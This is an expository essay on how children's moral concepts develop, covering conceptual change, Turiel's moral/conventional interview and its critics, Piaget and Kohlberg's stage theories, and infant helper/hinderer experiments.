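# How Children's Moral Concepts Change, and Which Values Stay the Same

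## What it means for a moral concept to change

Moral development is the process by which people form views about how they ought to treat one another. Psychologists study it mostly in children. They ask children what they think of short stories about people who hit, share, lie or break rules, and they watch what children do when someone cries or when there are too few toys to go round. A four-year-old and a ten-year-old will often judge the same story differently.

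A moral judgment depends on what a child believes the facts are as well as on what she cares about, so a ten-year-old may judge an act differently from a four-year-old without having different values. Sometimes the values do change, but children also learn a great many facts in those six years. A child who has just heard about germs may start to disapprove of coughing on people, though she already minded when others fell ill. Researchers disagree about how much of moral growth comes from learning facts in this way.

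A moral judgment has two parts. Its evaluative commitment is a standing concern, such as that hurting people is bad, which gives the judgment its force. Its factual grounding consists of the beliefs about the world that determine which acts the concern applies to, such as the belief that coughing spreads illness. Without the concern, that belief would be only medical information. The psychologist Cecilia Wainryb, who ran experiments on beliefs of this kind, calls them informational assumptions.

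"Concept" is harder to define. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey (*Science Education as Conceptual Change*, 2000) describes concepts as units of mental representation, each roughly equivalent to a single word, such as *animal*, *heat* or *alive*. People use them to sort things, to explain and to draw inferences. For example, someone who hears that aardvarks are mammals can infer that they bear live young. A concept's extension is the set of things a person applies it to. Carey also distinguishes a concept's core properties from its peripheral ones, partly by explanatory depth. Biological inheritance explains why children look like their parents, but family resemblance does not explain inheritance, so inheritance is closer to the core.

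A person can believe things about dogs that are not part of what she means by "dog". In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey argues that a concept gets its content partly from the things it refers to and partly from some of the inferences a person makes with it. She leaves psychologists the challenge of working out which inferences fix the meaning and which only express beliefs. So there is no agreed test that separates a new concept from a new opinion, and much of the argument about children depends on how researchers tell the two apart.

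### Learning a fact and changing a concept

Carey's own example comes from biology. In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, Carey (1988) describes how Barbara Dosher, who doubted Carey's claim that preschoolers have a different concept of *baby*, tested it on her four-year-old son. She asked him whether pigeons have baby pigeons, and he said they do, and that dogs have baby dogs and cows have baby cows. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and said that worms have "short worms". He explained that babies are small, helpless versions of bigger creatures, which have to look after them, and that a small worm isn't a baby because it can do about as much as a large one. He allowed that you could call short worms babies, but said that you might as well talk of baby rocks.

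The boy may have the same concept as his mother and simply be wrong about worms, in which case one new fact would correct him. This would be belief revision, in which the child uses his existing concepts to state a new belief. Conceptual change goes further and alters what a concept means or what it is built from. Carey grants that the anecdote fits either reading. She bases her case for conceptual change on a cluster of ideas that, she argues, children rework together between about 4 and 10, and this reworking takes several forms.

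One kind of change is differentiation, in which a single concept splits into two or more. Adults call both a dead grandfather and a table "not alive", but they know that these are different conditions. On Carey's evidence, preschoolers do not separate them. When asked for examples of things that are not alive, they offer George Washington, monsters, fairies and pictures, but not tables or chairs. Carey's daughter, at three, found it funny that you can still see statues although they aren't alive, because her grandfather was dead and she could not see him. In a 1940 study, Russell and Dennis asked children whether a car was "alive or dead", a question that makes no sense to an adult. The answers were indistinguishable from those children give when asked whether a car is alive or not alive.

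Coalescence is the reverse process. Preschoolers treat animals as things that act and plants as inert things, closer to rocks. Only later do they bring the two together as *living thing*, an idea that has no role in their earlier thinking. The third form explains the worm example. To a four-year-old, a baby is something small and helpless. For an older child, the core of the concept is being some creature's offspring, and helplessness is a peripheral property, common among babies but not required. The concept's extension also changes to include worms.

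On Carey's account, a preschooler who insists that cars are alive holds a true belief, but frames it in a concept that adults do not share. Parts of this account are still disputed. Other researchers think that preschoolers already have a kind of biology, and Carey later reported that newer work puts the change closer to age 7 or 8 than to 10.

Khalidi (1998), in *Incommensurability in cognitive guise*, thinks that Carey posits different concepts where false beliefs would explain the evidence. He suggests that Dosher's son has our concept *baby* but believes that worms have none and that babies are behaviourally feeble versions of adults. A difference in extension does not by itself show a difference in concept. The child's "alive" might mean what adults mean by *active*, so that a child who calls the sun alive is saying that it is active. Khalidi concedes, however, that no adult word fits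 the child's "dead", and that an interpreter may have to coin one. He and Carey agree about the best-supported case, but differ over how far conceptual change extends to neighbouring ideas. *Baby* does look like the weaker example, because the evidence about "not alive" comes from several kinds of question, and the answers fit together in a way that one false belief would not explain.

Carey illustrates a further complication with a case from the history of physics. Seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence worked with a single notion, degree of heat, which in some contexts corresponds to what physicists now call heat and in others to temperature. People with one fused concept could have written such texts, but so could people who had both concepts and wrongly believed that the two quantities always rise and fall together, or people who lacked one of the concepts. Carey and her colleague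 Marianne Wiser concluded that the concept was fused only after working out its role in the experimenters' theory, where it had both causal strength and intensity, which the experimenters never tried to measure separately. The same problem arises with moral concepts. Suppose a young child calls every punished act naughty and every naughty act punishable. She may have one idea where adults have two, or she may have both ideas and believe that adults never punish the wrong person. A single story cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the child would give the same answer either way.

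### Four things that can change

When a child's moral judgment changes, at least four different things may have changed underneath it.

The simplest change is in a factual belief. A child learns that coughing spreads illness, or that the dog was frightened rather than fierce, and her moral judgment changes while her concepts and concerns stay the same.

The extension of a concept may also change. A child who thinks she owes a fair share to everyone in her playgroup may come to think she owes one to the newcomer as well, and later to children she has never met. Extension is the easiest of the four to observe, since a researcher only has to ask which cases count. It is also the least informative, because it usually changes as a result of something else. The child may have learned a fact about newcomers, such as that they get hungry too, or changed her idea of what fairness requires.

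A change in the criterion for applying a concept is subtler. In 1984, Keil and Batterman told children about a smelly, mean old man with a gun in his pocket who comes to the house and takes the colour television, because the parents no longer want it and have told him he can have it. Adults do not think he is a robber, but young children are willing to call him one. *A Rational Constructivist Account of the Characteristic-to-Defining Shift* (Mollica, Wade and Piantadosi, 2017) reports that the experiment compared kindergartners, second graders and fourth graders, and that the younger children more often applied words to cases that had the typical features but lacked the defining one. The criterion for *robber* changes from looking and acting like a robber to taking things without permission. Younger and older children may think robbery equally bad. Keil and Batterman were testing the meanings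 of words, so their results do not show whether the younger children also condemned the man.

A learner can replace a superficial criterion for a concept with a deeper one without first acquiring a new capacity for abstract thought. Mollica and colleagues showed this with a computer model that learns family words such as "grandma" from examples of their use. The model could form hypotheses based on either typical traits or family relations, and it had a built-in preference for simple hypotheses. After three examples, its best guesses were that grandmas are outgoing, or nosy, or small. After about thirteen, the relational definition had begun to rival these, and with more examples it became the best guess. The model's learning mechanism stayed the same throughout. The simulation cannot establish that children learn this way, though. Its data came partly from the family trees of two adult informants,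 and it never fully learned "uncle".

Last, the concern itself may change. Imagine a boy who reads his sister's diary whenever he is sure she will never find out. He knows that it is hers and that she would be upset if she knew, but he thinks reading it in secret does no harm. Two years later, he thinks reading it is wrong even if she never finds out. He has learned nothing new about diaries or his sister, but he has come to care about privacy. "Change of values" describes this case best, and to establish it a researcher has to rule out the other three.

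The four can also overlap, and here Carey's work on children's understanding of biology bears directly on morals. Her daughter, at about three and a half, wondered whether dead people have bathrooms under the ground. A child who thinks of the dead in that way could reasonably worry that her dead grandfather is cold. Once she understands death as the breakdown of the body, she no longer has a reason to worry. She still cares just as much that people not be cold, but her concept of death has changed, so that concern no longer extends to her grandfather.

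### A small model

A toy model makes it easier to see how a judgment can move while a value stays still. The model is the author's own illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment:

*wrongness of an act = strength of a concern × believed chance that the act offends it*

Suppose a child strongly objects to making other people ill, and the strength of that concern is 10. She sees someone give a classmate a biscuit with nuts in it. She has never heard of allergies, so for her the chance that the biscuit will make him ill is 0. The act scores 10 × 0 = 0, and she thinks it is kind. Then she learns that nuts make this classmate ill. She now puts the chance of harm at 0.6, so the same act scores 10 × 0.6 = 6. Her verdict has changed from "nice" to "you shouldn't do that", but the strength of her concern is still 10.

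Another child could go from 0 to 6 in a different way. He knew about the allergy and put the chance that his classmate would fall ill at 0.6 all along, but he did not care, so his concern was 0. Then he came to care, and his concern rose to 10. Anyone who recorded only the two children's verdicts would see the same change in both, though only the second child has acquired a value. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out what each child believed about the biscuit, as well as what each thought of the person who offered it.

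The second term of the formula, the believed chance, depends on the child's criterion as well as on her factual beliefs. Suppose a girl has always known that teasing makes children cry, but by "hurting" she means only injury to the body. The believed chance that teasing offends her concern about hurting is 0. If her idea of hurting widens to include distress, the chance may jump to 0.9 and the score to 9, though she has learned nothing new about teasing and her concern is no stronger. Carey and Khalidi disagree on questions like whether this is the same concern applied more widely or a new concern with the same name.

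The model also covers only one concern at a time, whereas real judgments often require coordination, the weighing of several concerns against each other. And it leaves out what the person who offered the biscuit knew or meant.

That omission matters because the best-known change in children's moral judgment concerns what was omitted. Between about 4 and 8, children increasingly judge people by what they intended and less by what resulted. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, ask whether this reflects a reorganization of concepts within morality, as the stage theorists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg believed, or only the growth of abilities outside it. These abilities include theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and executive function, which helps a child hold several pieces of information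 together and weigh them. The same question arises when children's judgments about harm, fairness, lying and rules change. Has their morality changed, or have they become better at seeing where concerns they already had apply?

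## The view that children separate morality from convention early

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed a test of whether young children mean anything more by "naughty" than "punished". After a child says that an act is wrong, the interviewer asks whether it would still be wrong if there were no rule against it. If by "naughty" she means only "what the teacher forbids", she should say that the act is not naughty when the teacher allows it.

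Turiel had studied under Lawrence Kohlberg, and the method tested his teacher's theory. Both Kohlberg and Jean Piaget believed that small children think of all rules in the same way. For Piaget, the young child is heteronomous, meaning that she takes morality to be obedience to rules set by someone in authority. Killen and Smetana (2015), in *Origins and Development of Morality*, report that Piaget thought this phase ended at 8 to 10, and that he credited the change to children's dealings with one another as equals, since parents have too much authority to bring it about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kohlberg thought that children between about two and a half and six understand wrong behaviour as little more than behaviour that usually gets punished. On both accounts, a four-year-old sees hitting and talking out of turn as the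 same sort of offence and separates morality from custom only later, a change Carey would call a differentiation.

Turiel argued that morality and convention are distinct domains from early childhood. With Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and Melanie Killen, he built this into social domain theory. The moral domain covers welfare, justice and rights. Conventions are arrangements that help a group run smoothly but could have been different, such as dress codes, table manners and what pupils call their teacher. A personal domain covers self and identity. On this view, children reason in all three domains side by side, so morality does not have to grow out of convention. Killen and Smetana trace their definition of the moral to philosophers in Kant's tradition, including Alan Gewirth, who held that moral requirements bind people regardless of local institutions, laws or etiquette.

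### Taking the rule away

The interview that Turiel designed is the moral/conventional task. It begins with a vignette, a story of a sentence or two about something a child might see at school. In a recent version for four-year-olds, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, used "This child hit this child" and "This child wore pajamas to school". The interviewer asks whether the act is bad, and then changes the circumstances one at a time. The wording varies with the child's age, but domain theorists expect answers like these:

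| The interviewer asks | About hitting | About pajamas at school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it okay to do that? | No | No |
| What if the teacher said it was okay? | Still not okay | Then it's okay |
| What if the school had no rule against it? | Still not okay | Then it's okay |
| What about a school in another country? | Wrong there too | It depends on that school |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts | You're not supposed to |

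Children tend to call both acts bad, so the opening question does little to show whether they see them differently. Smetana and her colleagues point out that any broken rule is, by definition, wrong and punishable. Researchers rely mainly on the answers to the next three questions, called criterion judgments. If a child thinks an act is wrong even with permission (authority independence) and wrong in other places and times (generalizability), researchers classify her judgment as moral. If she thinks the act becomes acceptable once the teacher or the other school allows it, they classify her judgment as conventional. They score her reasons separately. Injury, unfairness and rights go with the moral pattern, while custom, good order, the teacher's authority and fear of punishment go with the conventional one.

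Turiel borrowed the criteria from philosophers. R. M. Hare had argued that moral rules must be universalizable, meaning that they may not mention particular people by name or description. Turiel turned this into a question a child can answer, such as whether it would also be wrong for a boy in another town to push someone off a swing. He took from Gewirth the idea that nobody can escape a moral obligation by appealing to an institution's practices, which is why children are asked about a principal who says that the school has no rule against pushing. "Moral" in this literature means the opposite of "non-moral", so a judgment can be moral without being correct. Someone who believed that writing with the left hand was wrong everywhere, no matter who permitted it, would also be making a moral judgment by these criteria.

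In terms of the toy model, the interviewer changes one of the child's factual beliefs and checks whether the verdict changes. Permission removes the grounds for objecting to pajamas, because the objection rested on what the people in charge wanted, but a punch hurts just as much when the teacher has allowed it. The task therefore shows which belief a verdict rests on. It shows less about how much the child cares, because children who mind other people's pain a little or a great deal can give the same answers throughout the table.

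A child might also insist that hitting is still wrong because she can't imagine a teacher allowing it, or because she expects her mother to punish her anyway. The remaining questions and the request for a reason help researchers catch such cases, so a study that asks only about permission is weaker.

### What the first studies found

In one of the theory's founding studies, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1978) observed real offences among children aged 3 to 5 in ten preschools. When a child did something wrong, one investigator recorded what happened while a second questioned a child who had seen it. The investigators inferred that the witness saw the act as moral if he said it was wrong whether or not there was a rule, and as conventional if he said it was wrong only because of a rule. Adults also classified the events,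 using criteria that made injuries, losses and broken promises moral, and messes, bad manners and skipping rope indoors conventional.

In the full study, the children agreed with the adults' classification in 83% of cases. Guessing would give about 50%, since the two categories were about equal in size. In an early conference report, Nucci and Turiel (1976) had found agreement in 43 of 46 cases, or 93%.

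In their 1976 paper, Nucci and Turiel also counted how people reacted in 98 events at the first four schools. Another child responded to 82.5% of the moral offences, and that child was almost always the victim. About two-thirds of these responses were emotional, with crying or angry commands, and in a third of cases the victim hit back or responded physically in some other way. Other children almost never reacted to conventional offences. In all but 4 of the 50, only an adult responded, usually with a command or a request to behave properly. Teachers were about equally forceful with both kinds, with average intensity scores of 1.42 for moral offences and 1.45 for conventional ones. One teacher ordered a boy who had been drawing where he shouldn't to stay after school and scrub it off. Nucci and Turiel concluded that children could not be using the strength of adult disapproval to tell the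 two kinds apart.

They thought the victims provided that cue. A child who hits someone sees straight away what hitting does, while a child who comes to school in pajamas learns only that the teacher objects. In the full study, however, adults and children responded to moral offences equally often. In the early figures, adults who stepped in on moral offences explained the injury or pointed out the victim's feelings 85% of the time. So these children were also hearing from adults why hitting is bad, and we cannot tell from the observations whether they would have worked it out alone.

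Smetana followed in 1981 with a study of children aged 2 to 4, according to *The Research of Children's Skills of Differing Moral and Social Rules*, a Turkish study of schoolchildren. *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* (2011), an encyclopedia article, concludes from her work and the preschool observations that by age 4, children distinguish fairly firmly between moral and conventional matters familiar from home or preschool. Neither study shows whether children that young make the same distinction in unfamiliar matters.

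*How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies in this tradition that support an early capacity for moral judgment. Three-year-olds say hitting is wrong even if teachers or parents allow it, and explain that it hurts. They also accept that pupils may call a teacher by her first name if she agrees. This contradicts Kohlberg's account, in which the youngest children take "wrong" to mean only "liable to punishment". If they did, they would say that a teacher's permission makes hitting acceptable, and most preschoolers in these studies say it does not. The findings differ partly because Turiel's group used simple stories suited to the children's age.

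However, children make finer distinctions than this two-way split. Nucci and Turiel counted "creating a mess" as a breach of convention. Dahl and Kim (2014), in *Why is it Bad to Make a Mess*, asked 58 children aged 3 to 5 about spills and similar nuisances, and found that the children distinguished these from breaches of convention, moral offences and acts that endanger only the person who does them. This departs even further from Piaget's single kind of rule, but it also means that the founding study's "conventional" category was partly a catch-all for acts that injured no one.

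A recent result from Yucel and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the theory. They asked 30 of the four-year-olds in their study whether each act the children had called bad would be okay if the teacher said so, and the answers did not distinguish moral offences from conventional ones. The group was small and the children took part by video call, so the result does not overturn decades of findings, but it suggests that four-year-olds' performance on the permission question, the best-known part of the task, depends on how the researcher asks it.

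### From a victim's tears to "you ought not"

Turiel describes how a child could conclude that hitting is wrong without anyone telling her. In his example, a nursery-school child who wants the swing pushes off the boy who is using it and hits him. A girl who sees this notices that the boy is in pain, and connects this with her own experience that pain is unpleasant. She also considers why the attacker did it and whether that was a good enough reason. Then she imagines the same scene without the blow. She prefers this version, in which the boy is unhurt, and infers that people ought not to hit each other.

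Turiel calls this construction because the girl builds the rule from events, using abilities that she also uses to understand other things, rather than getting it from an adult or having it from birth. Her judgment does not depend on a rule, because she did not use one to form it. This also accounts for the moral pattern of answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the origin of those answers among the things that Turiel leaves unexplained, but this gap looks fairly easy to close. If the girl objects to hitting because it hurts, and she understands that permission does not stop the pain, she can answer the question about the teacher.

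The last step of the construction is harder to defend. The girl may think it would be better if the boy were not hurt, but it does not follow that anyone ought to do anything. If a boy cries because he came last in a race, she can imagine him not crying and prefer that, but she does not conclude that people ought not to win races. Something has to distinguish this case from the hitting. Turiel would probably point to the attacker's motive, since he says that the child weighs whether it was valid. But then the girl must already know that wanting a turn on the swing is a poor reason for hitting someone, while wanting to win is a good reason for running fast. The account was supposed to explain how she acquires moral knowledge like this.

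A defender could make the inference work by adding a premise, for instance that people ought not to hurt others without good reason. But that premise is very nearly the concern whose origin is in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related difficulty with an earlier step in the argument. Turiel does not explain why the girl prefers the version in which the victim is unhurt. She knows from her own experience that pain is bad for whoever feels it, but that could just as easily make her glad that it was somebody else.

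The construction explains well how a child who already minds other people's suffering comes to apply that concern to pushing, hitting and snatching without separate lessons on each. In the terms used here, it accounts for the concern's factual grounding and its extension. Where the concern comes from remains an open question, and nativists and socialization theorists have their own proposals.

### What changes afterwards

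Social domain theorists think moral development continues after age 4. Smetana's four-year-olds could sort familiar offences into moral and conventional ones. *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* describes older children extending the distinction to unfamiliar issues and using more abstract criteria, such as whether an act would be wrong in other cultures. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science groups later changes by source.

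Some changes in children's moral judgments come from new knowledge. As they grow up, children may learn that poverty is caused by how a society works as well as by what poor people do, and become more supportive of redistributing wealth. Domain theorists would say these children cared about fairness all along and now see another case of unfairness. Wainryb's experiments on informational assumptions test this kind of explanation.

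Other changes come from children getting better at weighing several concerns together. Older children are more willing to make exceptions to a principle, and will sometimes approve of an unequal division or of not helping someone in need. Suppose one child has waited ten minutes for the swing, and another, who has just arrived, is crying for it. A small child may consider only the crying or only who was first in line. An older child can consider both and decide, for example, that the child who waited should go first but take a short turn. She may have had both concerns when she was younger and since learned to take both into account.

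People also acquire new concerns, such as political rights or, in religious communities, divine commands. This is clearly a change of values, and domain theorists accept it. *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy* suggests that children may also come to give certain moral principles priority over others. In the toy model, that would change the relative strength of concerns, even if no concern appeared or vanished.

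The theory allows a person's values to change, but it claims that a concern for welfare and fairness is present from about the third or fourth year and that later additions build on it without replacing it. Piaget and Kohlberg, by contrast, believed that justice replaced obedience.

The evidence that early moral concepts persist is weaker than the evidence that they appear early. Four-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds may both say that hitting is wrong in every country, but the younger group may be thinking of bruises, and the older group of humiliation as well. The task was designed to tell moral from conventional judgments, and an interviewer who uses only clear cases will not notice that the idea of harm has broadened between those ages. Fairness is a harder case, because the four-year-olds in Yucel and colleagues' study rated taking more chalk than another child about as bad as breaking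 a convention, and less bad than hitting. At that age, the evidence for concern about bodily harm is much stronger than the evidence for the wider claim about welfare and fairness together.

### Does the interview find moral judgments?

Critics of Turiel mostly accept that small children treat rules about hitting differently from rules about pajamas, but they doubt that this amounts to a distinction between morality and convention. They question why a judgment should count as moral just because it doesn't depend on authority and applies across different settings.

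Turiel took his criteria from a philosophical debate that had ended without agreement. Some philosophers thought that moral rules must override all others, some that breaking them must bring blame or guilt, and some that the word "moral" has no necessary conditions. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that many moral judgments are not universalizable. A woman may decide that she must give up her career to look after her father, and consider this a moral decision, without thinking that every daughter must do the same. Turiel chose features that suited an interview and did not try to settle these disputes. Smetana herself has described the interview's dimensions as "hypothesized" by researchers to separate moral from conventional rules.

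The early evidence is also somewhat circular. Researchers picked acts that seemed to them obviously moral or obviously conventional, and children's answers fell into two matching groups. This was a real discovery, since the answers might have come out otherwise. But it cannot show that the criteria work for acts on which researchers have no clear opinion beforehand. Turiel ran into this problem in 1991, when he, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Wainryb interviewed American high school and college students about incest. A substantial number gave the full moral pattern, but few of these mentioned harm, justice or rights. They spoke instead of what is natural or normal, or of custom. The researchers decided to keep the word "moral" for clearer cases, which makes the boundary partly a matter of terminology.

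The philosopher Victor Kumar gives the most ambitious reply, arguing that moral judgment is a natural kind. A natural kind is a grouping that exists in the world independently of how people define their words, such as gold. Chemists started with samples that everyone called gold, looked for properties that these shared and other metals lacked, and ended with an account that could overrule common usage. Psychologists can do the same with moral judgments, starting with obvious examples. If authority independence and generalizability regularly occur together in those examples, and are missing from most judgments that are obviously not moral, then the task has found what moral judgments have in common. On this reply, it doesn't matter that philosophers failed to agree on a definition, because psychologists didn't need one to start.

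Kumar's view that moral judgment is a natural kind depends on its features occurring together. If they did not, "moral judgment" might cover several things that only look alike, just as jewellers long used "jade" for two different minerals. In many studies they do occur together, in participants from toddlers to adults, from several nations and religions, and in children with autism. The known exceptions include Orthodox Jewish children, who told Nucci and Turiel that some religious rules hold whatever the authorities say but do not apply to people elsewhere. American college students took a similar view of a breach of etiquette. Kumar answers that a natural kind can have exceptions as long as the features mostly occur together.

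This defence creates a problem for Turiel, though. If the criteria define moral judgment, then the students who judged incest wrong in every country, whatever the law, were making moral judgments. The claim that morality is about harm, justice and rights is then only a generalization, and their judgments are counterexamples to it. Kumar's argument therefore supports the interview more than it supports Turiel's view of what morality is about.

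Nearly all the supporting evidence comes from what Kelly and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, call schoolyard transgressions. When they asked about adult wrongs such as whipping and slavery, the features said to mark moral violations often did not occur together, and a later study of several societies reported something similar. Defenders of the interview dispute the methods of both studies. Researchers have also never used the interview for most of the offences that people around the world regard as grave, such as apostasy, speaking ill of the dead and marrying a cousin.

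## Three rival views of where moral concepts come from

Turiel's account starts with children who already mind when other people are in pain, but it doesn't explain why they mind. Three other views try to explain where moral concepts come from. Piaget and Kohlberg thought that children start with a crude idea of right and wrong and later replace it. The psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom think that babies are born with the beginnings of a moral sense, which learning then extends. Others think that children adopt the rules of the people around them, and that emotions give some of these rules special force. Each view has implications for which parts of a child's morality will last into adulthood, though its defenders don't always state them.

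### Rebuilding the concept

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget traced a child's idea of a rule to the relationship in which she learned it. A small child has what he called unilateral respect for her parents, a mixture of affection and fear. They give her orders and she gives them none, so she sees a rule as something handed down that nobody may change. But when two seven-year-old playmates both want a tricycle, neither can order the other around, and either can go home. To keep playing, they have to find terms that both will accept, and a girl who proposes "whoever has it can keep it" soon learns how that feels when the other child has it. Piaget called the attitude that grows out of such dealings mutual respect. A child who has it feels bound by a rule because she would want her friend to follow it too.

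Piaget thought that one-sided respect for adults and mutual respect between equals can both occur in the same child, with mutual respect gradually gaining ground. He looked for signs of this in how children judge accidents and lies and in what they say about the rules of marbles. On his account, respect for other people lasts, while the child's idea of what makes an act wrong changes from disobedience to unfair dealing. For example, a child might first think that taking someone's tricycle is wrong because it is disobedient, and later because it is unfair.

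Kohlberg extended the account into adulthood. He told people stories about moral dilemmas and asked what the characters should do and why. In the best-known story, Heinz's wife is dying of cancer. A druggist has a medicine that might save her, but he charges ten times what it costs him to make, and Heinz can raise only half the price. Should Heinz steal it? Kohlberg sorted people into six stages by the reasons they gave, and cared little whether they said yes or no. The table gives an invented reason for each stage.

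| Stage | What makes an act right | A reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | He shouldn't steal it, because he'll go to jail |
| 2 | Serving one's interests and trading favours | He should, if he wants his wife back |
| 3 | Being good in the eyes of those close to you | He should, because a good husband would |
| 4 | Keeping the law and doing one's duty | He shouldn't, because no shop could stay open if everyone did this |
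| 5 | Agreements that protect basic rights | He should, because laws exist to protect people's lives |
| 6 | Principles anyone could accept in anyone's place | He should, and he should do it for a stranger too |

Kohlberg thought that people move to a higher stage of moral reasoning when they meet problems their current way of thinking can't handle. For example, someone who sees morality as trading favours can't say what she owes a person who can never return one.

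Kohlberg believed that people care about some things at every stage, such as life, property, promises and punishment. In a 1968 essay, he illustrated this with a boy called Tommy. At ten, Tommy thought it better to save many unimportant people than one important person, because together they would own a lot more furniture. At thirteen, asked about mercy killing, he said that a husband wouldn't want his wife put to death, since you can get a new wife but it isn't really the same. By sixteen, he was talking about what a human being means to a family. Tommy wanted lives saved at all three ages, but his reasons for valuing a life changed so much that it is hard to say whether he had one concern that developed or three different ones.

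The best evidence for the stages comes from a study in which Kohlberg and his colleagues interviewed 58 boys from the Chicago area every three or four years for two decades. The boys moved up in order and hardly ever skipped a stage or slipped back, though few got past Stage 4. Most research on moral development does not follow the same people for so long, and this study shows that something develops in a regular order.

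It is less clear that Kohlberg's interview measured moral concepts, because it depends on how well people explain themselves, and people can judge well and explain badly. Rottman and Young, in *Mechanisms of Moral Development*, describe adults who would allow someone to switch a runaway train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five, but would not allow him to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path to save the same five. Often these adults can't state a principle that separates the two cases. Children of 3 to 5 make the same distinction when the stories suit their age, yet if asked about Heinz, they would probably give Stage 1 explanations. Kohlberg could fairly reply that he was studying reasoning, and that a person who can state a principle can apply it to new cases. Even so, the judgments may have been there early, and the boys from Chicago may have been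 learning to defend them.

Piaget and Kohlberg proposed particular sequences of moral development. The theory-theory of concepts, which Carey and others developed for ideas like *animal*, is more general. It holds that a concept is itself a small theory, which people revise as they revise any theory. The philosopher John Jung Park extends this view to morality in *The Theory-Theory of Moral Concepts*. He contrasts it with the view that a concept is a prototype, a summary of typical features. On the prototype view, the summary for *dog* might include barking, having four legs and playing fetch, and anything that matches it closely enough counts as a dog.

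People don't always classify things by their typical features. In 1989 Keil told children and adults about an animal that looks and sounds like a horse, wears a saddle and eats hay, but that scientists find has the insides of a cow. Older children and adults decided that it was really a cow, because they had a theory that an animal's hidden nature makes it what it is. A theory can shape a concept even when it is false. Bananas and boomerangs are equally curved, but people think the curve matters more to a boomerang because they wrongly believe it makes the boomerang come back.

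Park suggests that a person's prototype of *right action* might be a loose collection that includes being generous, preventing harm and not breaking the law. The person's theory of right action would be a master principle that explains the collection, such as obeying God's commands or doing what a virtuous person would do. Someone who believes that one must obey God can work out from this that she must not lie or steal, and can explain why.

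Suppose a girl whose idea of rightness depends on her belief in God loses her faith. She may start to lie. More likely, she finds another reason not to, perhaps that people can't plan anything together if they can't trust each other. She still calls the same acts wrong, but her concept of wrongness has changed. A researcher who asked her only which acts are wrong would miss the change. Her case also shows why the theory-theory makes it hard to separate evaluative commitments neatly from factual grounding. If her belief about God was part of what she meant by "right", she had no separate concern for the new belief to attach to. Someone who thinks she did have one, such as a concern not to betray people, has to show that it affected how she thought or acted before she lost her faith.

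Park admits that the evidence for the theory-theory of moral concepts is thin. He writes that nobody had run an experiment designed to test it, so he relies on studies that psychologists made for other purposes and claims only that people sometimes use theories in moral judgment. His caution is reasonable, because James Hampton found prototype structure in the abstract concepts *science* and *crime* but not in *belief* and *instinct*, so results about concrete concepts such as *horse* may not carry over to right and wrong. Master principles also seem more typical of a thoughtful adolescent than of a four-year-old, so the view probably applies best to the later years.

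### An innate core that learning extends

In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom published an experiment in *Nature* that seemed to show moral evaluation in babies who could not yet talk. The babies, aged six and ten months, watched a red circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. Twice it got halfway and slid back. On its third attempt, a helper, such as a yellow triangle, pushed it to the top in some trials, and a hinderer, such as a blue square, pushed it back down in others. An experimenter then offered the baby the helper and the hinderer.

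Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper, and so did all 12 of the six-month-olds. If the six-month-olds had reached at random, all 12 would have chosen the helper only about once in 4,000 tries. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the climber with an object that had no eyes and did not seem to be trying to get anywhere. Babies then showed no preference between the shape that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down, so they did not simply like upward pushes. The ten-month-olds, but not the six-month-olds, also looked longer when the climber later approached the hinderer rather than the helper, as if this surprised them.

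Many experiments followed, with other characters and goals. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* describes one in which a puppet plays with a ball and drops it. A second puppet gives the ball back, and a third runs off with it. Five-month-olds reached for the puppet that gave it back, and three-month-olds, who can't reach reliably, looked at that puppet more. The experimenter who held up the puppets did not know which one had given the ball back.

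If babies this young already favour those who help, what is left for a child to learn? Bloom and Wynn took up this question in "What Develops in Moral Development?", a chapter in Barner and Baron's *Core Knowledge and Conceptual Change* (2016). Bloom had already given an answer in his book *Just Babies* (2013). He thinks babies are born with some capacity to tell kind acts from cruel ones, some feeling for others in distress and a rudimentary sense of fairness. In his view, these capacities are narrow, since babies care about the people they know and are wary of strangers. He credits reason and culture with the idea that a stranger's pain counts as much as a cousin's.

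Bloom's view predicts that the core concern should stay the same throughout life but cover more people over time. Consistent with this, Rhodes and Chalik (2013) reported that children aged 3 to 9 did not treat hurting someone's feelings as wrong in itself when the victim belonged to another group. On Bloom's view, these children have the adult concern but have not yet applied it to everyone. The result would be awkward for domain theorists, who expect children to generalize about harm from an early age. It also fits the idea that children learn rules about how to treat their own group, so it does not specifically support an innate core.

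Rottman and Young defend a version that allows more variation between cultures. They borrow the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's comparison of the moral mind to a tongue. Everyone has the same few kinds of taste bud, but children in different places grow up to like different food. Similarly, Rottman and Young suggest that babies have several innate sensitivities, including some unrelated to harm, and that culture adjusts how strongly each one responds and to what. Children like sugar without being taught but need a good deal of encouragement to like chilli, and the two likewise expect culture to change some moral responses more than others.

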